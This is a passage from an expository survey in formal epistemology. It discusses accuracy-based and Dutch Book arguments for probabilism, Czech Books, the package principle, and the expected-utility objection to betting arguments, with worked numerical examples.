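The argument from chance also has a parody. Suppose a mischievous god convinces you that some incoherent credences are the only rational response to your evidence. If you should then adopt them, reasoning like Joyce's would show that nothing dominates them either. You could reply that the god has told you something false, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that restricting the principle to coherent credences is unmotivated until you have established probabilism. The parody is weaker than the original in one respect, since it is much less clear that you should defer to a deceiver about what is rational than that you should defer to known chances about a die.

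### Later accuracy arguments

Most later theorems replace Coherent Admissibility with strict propriety. A measure is strictly proper if anyone with coherent credences expects their own credences to be more accurate than any others. Squared error is strictly proper, as the calculation above shows, and so are many other measures. In 2009, Joel Predd and colleagues proved that if a measure is continuous and strictly proper, and adds up a separate score for each proposition, then for every incoherent set of credences there is a coherent set that dominates it.

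Richard Pettigrew later announced that the adding-up condition was unnecessary. His proof had a flaw, but Michael Nielsen and Alexander Pruss found correct ones, and Pruss also showed that a condition weaker than continuity is enough. Nielsen also weakened strict propriety, so that a coherent person may expect some other coherent credences to do as well as her own but must still expect all incoherent ones to do worse.

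None of this removes the assumption that Hájek challenged. Pruss (2022) observes in *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism* that the arguments always assume propriety, on which a coherent person never expects other credences to be more accurate than hers. Joyce's 2009 theorem instead assumes Coherent Admissibility, which says that nothing dominates coherent credences. Strict propriety is a stronger assumption, since it implies Coherent Admissibility. An opponent can ask why only coherent people should be entitled to expect their own credences to be the most accurate. If incoherent people were entitled to this too, and never expected a set of credences to be more accurate than one that dominates it, the theorem would fail.

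One way to meet the charge is to derive strict propriety from a premise that doesn't mention coherence. Pettigrew tried this in 2016, and he and Robert Williams improved the derivation in 2023. They start from Ramsey's remark that the best degree of belief that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome is generally the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. Their Calibration Test applies to people who have the same credence in every proposition they consider. If two out of three of those propositions are true, the most accurate such credence must be 2/3.

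Suppose that k out of n propositions are true and that you have a credence of x in each. If a measure uses the same penalties for every proposition, your average penalty is

(k/n) × (penalty for x in a truth) + (1 − k/n) × (penalty for x in a falsehood).

The Calibration Test requires this penalty to be lowest when x = k/n. It is also the expected penalty of credence x for someone whose credence is k/n, so the measure is strictly proper for every credence that is a fraction. Williams and Pettigrew show that the test, continuity and adding up together pick out exactly the strictly proper measures. The test rules out measuring error by the plain difference between credence and truth value. If one of three propositions is true and you give each credence x, your total error on that measure is (1 − x) + 2x = 1 + x, which is lowest when x = 0 instead of 1/3.

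This improves on assuming Coherent Admissibility, but the test isn't neutral either. Exactly one of "rain" and "no rain" is true, so the test makes credences of 0.5 in each more accurate than 0.45 in each, whatever the weather. Joyce declined to assume a related principle about estimating frequencies because an opponent would ask what prevents a rational person from having credences of 0.45 in both while knowing that exactly half of them are true. The test is also less compelling for unrelated propositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with a credence of 1/3 in each of three claims, about the capital of Ghana, Serena Williams's sport and the author of *The Golden Notebook*. It is hard to see why she does best if exactly one of them is true.

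Even if measures should be strictly proper, there are many to choose from, and different rivals to your credences may do better on different measures. Aaron Bronfman, Franz Huber and Hájek each raised this problem. Joyce compares it to having two theories of well-being. On one, people in Boston would be better off in Sydney but worse off in Coober Pedy, and on the other, the reverse is true. Both theories imply that Bostonians would be better off somewhere in Australia, but it doesn't follow that they should move there. Joyce replies that the problem disappears if only one measure is correct in any given context, even if we don't know which.

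In 2017 Ben Levinstein, building on work by Mark Schervish, derived strictly proper measures in a different way. He scores a credence by how well you would do, on average over many possible decisions, if you acted on it. Any continuous way of averaging gives a strictly proper score. This explains why such measures matter, but it appeals to the practical value of credences, which Joyce had wanted to leave out.

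## Since 2008: what the repaired argument shows

Once favourable bets count, everyone is open to sure gains, but only incoherent people are open to a sure loss. In *Arguments For—Or Against—Probabilism?*, Hájek nevertheless raised a dilemma about why the loss matters. If the loss itself is the problem, an incoherent person can foresee it and decline the bets. If the loss is only a sign that she values things inconsistently, a sure gain is just as good a sign. The argument would then also need a proof that coherent people have no such inconsistency, which nobody had given.

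### Seeing the loss coming

Someone with fair prices of 30, 40 and 80 cents can work out as well as any bookie that the three bets together will cost her 10 cents, and turn one of them down. Susan Vineberg remarks in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that assuming she always accepts a fair-or-favourable bet only gives the argument a false premise.

Vineberg accepts that the repair, which counts favourable bets, stops the Dutch Book and Czech Book arguments from cancelling out, but an incoherent person may still end up on the winning side. This can happen even when she must post prices and let an opponent choose the side of each bet, if the opponent is as obliging as the bettor Skyrms imagined.

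The prices you should post can also differ from the credences you should have. Suppose you must post a price for a bet that pays a dollar if a statement is true. You know the statement is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, but you have no idea which. Any price between zero and a dollar exposes you to a sure loss. You may do better to post zero or a dollar, since the price you choose might be right. Your evidence could still make 0.5 the reasonable credence.

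In 1991 David Christensen made a related point, which Hájek repeats in his survey. If a Bayesian Thought Police tortured everyone who violated the laws of probability, people would have an excellent practical reason to be coherent, but that would not show that incoherent beliefs are wrong as beliefs.

### Two prices for one thing

Ramsey's own explanation was that an incoherent person would choose differently depending on how someone worded the same options, which he thought absurd. Skyrms took up this reading when he traced the fault in the horse example to two prices, 80 and 70 cents, for the same thing. In 1993 Brad Armendt named the fault "divided-mind inconsistency". A person with a divided mind gives the same thing two different values, and both guide her choices.

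On this reading, the Czech Book is further evidence of the fault rather than a parody. Vineberg likewise concludes that if the fault lies in a person's valuations, it doesn't matter that the person might refuse to bet or might come out ahead. Hájek is right that this version of the argument works as well with Czech Books, but that seems to count against the importance of losing money rather than against probabilism.

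His demand for a converse is harder to meet. The Converse Dutch Book theorem shows that coherent people are not open to a sure loss, but not that they never value one thing in two ways. Someone with coherent credences might still like an operation better when the surgeon mentions a 90% survival rate than when she mentions a 10% death rate.

For finite sets of bets, part of the missing proof is easy. If you are coherent and value each set at the sum of its members' expected values, that sum depends only on the set's total payoff in each possible case and your probability for each case. Two sets that pay the same in every case then have the same value for you, however anyone describes them. This proof doesn't cover the operation, but it isn't obvious that an argument about credences has to cover every kind of inconsistency.

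The diagnosis fits some violations of the axioms better than others. Vineberg's example is someone who is less than certain of Fermat's Last Theorem, perhaps because she hasn't heard that there is a proof. She has only one credence in one proposition, so it isn't obvious what she values in two different ways. One answer is that she values a plain dollar at a dollar and a bet that pays a dollar if the theorem is true at less, although the two pay the same in every possible case. But she can't know this without knowing that the theorem is true. Hájek wonders whether this is inconsistency or just a failure of logical omniscience, "a sin of omission". He adds that the difference may not matter if an ideally rational person would avoid both.

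Anna Mahtani (2014), in *Dutch books, coherence, and logical consistency*, tied incoherence more closely to logic. A set of sentences is logically inconsistent if they can't all be true under any interpretation of their non-logical words. On her account, you are incoherent if you would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims involved. For example, if you would pay 60 cents for a $1 bet on "it will rain" and 60 cents for a $1 bet on "it will not rain", you lose 20 cents whatever "rain" means. The Dutch Book arguments for the probability axioms use bets that lose in this way. A similar argument for the principle of Reflection, on which your credence now should match what you expect your credence to be later, does not. Mahtani defines incoherence only in terms of losses, but reversing the bets produces a gain under every interpretation, so Czech Books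 would pick out the same people.

### The package principle

In the horse example, the bettor priced one bet at 30 cents and the other at 40, but she never priced the two together. Her critic added the prices to get 70 cents. The charge of double pricing therefore relies on the package principle, that a set of bets is worth the sum of what its members are worth separately.

The principle does not always hold. Vineberg describes a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He might pay $2 for either of two wagers that could win him enough for a newspaper to read on the way. But he could rationally refuse to make both, because he might then have to walk home.

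Frederic Schick in 1986 and Patrick Maher in 1993 objected to the principle because being willing to make each of several bets does not commit you to making them all. In *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, Wolfgang Schwarz points out that if an incoherent person cares about the net result of her transactions, it isn't clear why she should make all three. Suppose she has bought the bet on "A or B" for 80 cents and sold the bet on A for 30. She stands to gain 50 cents if B is true and lose 50 cents otherwise. Selling the bet on B for 40 cents would turn this gamble into a certain loss of 10 cents, and she may prefer to keep the gamble.

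Measuring the stakes in utility, as Ramsey did, solves the problem of the bus fare, but not of cases in which making one bet changes the value of another. Hájek imagines being confident that Labour will win the next election and that his wife is in a good mood. She hates his betting on politics, so if he bets on Labour, a bet on her mood becomes less attractive. Excluding such cases by definition doesn't work either, because someone's only incoherent credences might concern propositions of this kind, and the Dutch Book theorem would then be false of that person.

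For small bets on a horse race, neither kind of interference is likely, so the package principle is a reasonable approximation, and Armendt thinks its assumptions generally hold. The objection is stronger against the claim that every violation of the axioms is irrational.

### A fault in the beliefs or in the valuations?

Christensen wanted to show that the fault lies in the credences. He found it implausible that being more confident in P than in "P or Q" is fundamentally a defect in someone's preferences. In 1996 he argued that credences "sanction" certain bets as fair, whether or not the person wants to bet, and that credences are defective if they sanction bets that together guarantee a loss. This argument still relied on the package principle, so in 2004 he turned to "simple agents", who value only money and value every dollar equally. He argued that incoherent credences are defective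 in simple agents, and concluded that the same credences are defective in everybody.

Vineberg replies that the defect in a simple agent could lie in the combination of her credences and preferences. The same credences might do no harm alongside different preferences. Vineberg adds that, because a simple agent wants only money, incoherence could be rational even for her if she were surrounded by "Czech bookies", who always put her on the winning side.

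The first reply is stronger. As Vineberg acknowledges, Christensen was looking for a logical defect, not a poor way of making money. In addition, Czech bookies give a simple agent a reason to be incoherent only if they insist on trading at exactly her prices. If they offer better terms, she can be coherent and still make a sure gain.

Vineberg thinks the argument still shows something about a person who uses her credences to value bets in the way it assumes. If she is incoherent, she will regard each bet in some set as fair even though together they guarantee a loss, and she could work this out from her credences alone. Her way of valuing options is self-defeating, which Vineberg calls an "evaluative defect". But the defect lies in her credences together with how she uses them, so to conclude that incoherent credences are irrational in themselves, one would have to show that rationality requires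 people to use credences in this way.

The defect also comes in degrees. In *Unsettled Thoughts*, Julia Staffel showed that incoherent credences can always be nudged towards coherence in a way that makes them more accurate and less open to Dutch Books. In *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Jason Konek agrees that being open to a Dutch Book is a sure sign of a flaw, but he doesn't think it measures how useful your credences are. In his view, their practical value lies in recommending actions that produce as much utility as possible.

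### The expected-utility objection

All these readings assume that credences match fair prices. In 2013 Brian Hedden argued that for some incoherent people they don't. He held that we should judge any action by adding up the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by our credence in that outcome. Suppose you buy a bet on X for q dollars, and write c for your credences. You gain 1 − q if X is true and lose q if it is false, so the bet is worth

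c(X)(1 − q) − c(not-X)q.

Your fair price is the value of q that makes this zero. Wroński and Godziszewski (2017), in *The Stubborn Non-probabilist*, give the solution:

q = c(X) / (c(X) + c(not-X)).

If your credences in X and not-X add up to 1, your fair price is your credence. Otherwise the two differ. Suppose your credences are 0.5 in X and 0.6 in not-X. If your fair prices equaled your credences, as is usually assumed, you would pay $1.10 for the two bets and get back only $1, which is a Dutch Book. Selling both would give you a Czech Book. The formula instead gives fair prices of 0.5/1.1 and 0.6/1.1, or about 45 and 55 cents. These add up to $1, so the two bets yield neither a Dutch Book nor a Czech Book.

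Negation Coherence is Hedden's name for the requirement that your credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1. The requirement follows from normalization and additivity, so anyone who takes for granted that credences match fair prices has already assumed part of what the argument is meant to prove.

The formula doesn't protect every incoherent person. Suppose exactly one of three horses will win. Your credence is 1/3 that any given horse will win and 1/2 that the winner will be one of any given pair. Your fair prices are then 40 cents for a single horse and 60 cents for a pair. If you buy separate bets on two horses and sell the bet on the pair, you pay 80 cents, take in 60, and lose 20 cents for certain. If you reverse the bets, you gain 20 cents.

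Wroński and Godziszewski show that you escape if and only if the prices the formula produces are coherent. Some very odd credences meet this condition. An earlier draft, Wroński's *A New Way to Block a Dutch Book Argument* (2015), gives an example that amounts to credences of −1/3 in heads, −1/3 in tails and −1 in "heads or tails". The formula turns these into sensible prices of 50 cents, 50 cents and a dollar. Wroński concluded only that this argument can't show that such a person is irrational.

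Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, consider someone with a credence of 0.75 in heads and 0.75 in tails who posts a price of 50 cents for a bet on each. If she makes this adjustment only when she meets a bookie, she dodges the argument without fixing the problem. If she makes it whenever she acts, 0.5 is her real credence and 0.75 is just a number she uses to calculate it. This is convincing if a credence is whatever guides action. Wroński and Godziszewski prefer to leave open what credences are, and see little to gain from defining them as betting prices.

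### Pettigrew's replies

In *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, Pettigrew (2018) points out that each way of setting prices gives strange results in some cases. Suppose you have a credence of 0.99 in a proposition and 0.99 in its negation. On the usual assumption, you should pay £98 for a bet on the proposition that returns £100, although you are as confident of losing £98 as of gaining £2. Hedden's rule does better here, but it has trouble with a different case. Two people both have a credence of 0 in no rain, but one has a credence of 0.99 in rain and the other only 0.01. Under Hedden's rule, both should pay anything up to the full £100 for a bet on rain, though surely the second person may refuse to pay £99.

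Hedden's rule can also give conflicting advice. Suppose your credences are 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, but only 0.2 in rain with wind, 0.2 in rain without wind, and 0.3 in each of the two dry possibilities. You must choose between a bet on rain and an equally priced bet on no rain. Under the rule, you should bet on rain if you consider just the first two possibilities, but against it if you consider the other four. Hedden answers that such credences are irrational. Pettigrew suggests instead that the rule permits choices rather than requiring them.

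His first reply is therefore that an incoherent person may follow either rule. Her credences then permit her to accept a sure loss, even if they don't require it. Pettigrew thinks this is enough to make them irrational.

His second reply accepts Hedden's rule and does without the bookie. One option dominates another if it is better however the world turns out. Take the credences of 0.5 in X and 0.6 in not-X that escaped the Dutch Book, and suppose your credence in any tautology is 1. Adapting Pettigrew's method, we can offer you a choice between two gifts:

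- The first pays 108 cents whatever happens. Its value to you is 1 × 108 = 108.
- The second pays 101 cents if X is true and 102 cents if it is false. Its value to you is 0.5 × 101 + 0.6 × 102 = 111.7.

You choose the second, although it pays at least 6 cents less in every case. This happens because your credences add up to 1.1 over one way of dividing the possibilities and to 1 over another. Pettigrew proves that whenever two such totals differ, there is some pair of options from which you will choose the worse one.

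If the totals are all the same, Hedden's rule never leads you to choose a dominated option. Your credences are then either coherent or a scaled-down version of coherent ones. Halving every credence, for example, halves every expected value, so your choices stay the same. To exclude scaled-down credences, Pettigrew returns to the usual prices, which he thinks are more plausible when your credence in the negation is 0. At those prices, someone with a credence of 0.5 in a tautology would sell a guaranteed dollar for 50 cents.

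That last step is open to question, because Wroński and Godziszewski consider it a mere convention that the scale ends at 1. For Pettigrew, 1 is the highest confidence anyone can have, so on his view a credence of 0.5 in a tautology is real doubt rather than certainty measured in a different unit.

The rest of his argument has no Czech counterpart. An incoherent person will also choose the better option from many pairs, but a coherent person always does, so incoherence has no advantage that offsets the fault. The argument also doesn't need the package principle, because the choice is between two whole options.

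### Refusing a sure gain

Some popular accounts, without citing a source, use "Czech Book" to mean bets that would guarantee you a gain but that you refuse. In Hájek's sense, you are willing to take those bets. The two usages support opposite conclusions, since refusing a guaranteed gain looks like a drawback of incoherence. The popular usage is based on a theorem that follows from the definitions.

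Suppose again that your fair prices are 30 cents for the bet on A, 40 for the bet on B and 80 for the bet on "A or B". Someone offers to sell you the first two bets for 32 and 42 cents, and to buy the third from you for 78. Each offer is 2 cents worse than your fair price, so you refuse all three. Yet accepting them all would have given you a sure gain of 4 cents, because you would have received 78 cents and paid 74, and the payouts on the bets would have cancelled as before.

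The same method works for any incoherent person. By the Czech Book theorem, some set of n bets at your fair prices guarantees you a gain of at least some amount G. If each bet is made worse for you by G/(2n), every bet becomes unfavourable and you refuse it. But the changes cost you only G/2 in total, so the set still guarantees you a gain of at least G/2.

This can't happen to a coherent person. If a finite set of bets gains in every possible case, its expected value is positive. As in the earlier proofs, a coherent person's expected value for the set is the sum of her expected values for the separate bets, so at least one bet must have a positive expected value. She finds that bet favourable, so she doesn't refuse them all.

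She may still miss the sure gain. Suppose her credences are 0.1 in A, 0.6 in B and 0.7 in "A or B". Given the same three offers, she refuses to pay 32 cents for the bet on A but accepts the other two. She then loses 64 cents if A is true and gains 36 cents otherwise. By her credences, her expected gain is 26 cents, which she reasonably prefers to a sure gain of 4 cents.

In this sense, refused Czech Books support probabilism, because incoherent people, unlike coherent ones, are open to refusing every bet in a set that guarantees a gain. To parody this argument, one would have to praise incoherent people for refusing every bet in some set that guarantees a loss. But coherent people do that too, for instance when they refuse to pay $1.20 for a guaranteed dollar.

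The theorem is the Dutch Book theorem with buyer and seller swapped. If you refuse to buy the bet on A for 32 cents because you value it at 30, you would gladly sell it for 32. Reversing all three offers therefore gives three bets that you find favourable and that together lose you 4 cents. The package principle matters here too, because someone who considered the three offers together could see the profit and accept them all. But declining every bet, which is an incoherent person's simplest defence against a Dutch Book, doesn't help her here, because the bets she declines would together have made her money.
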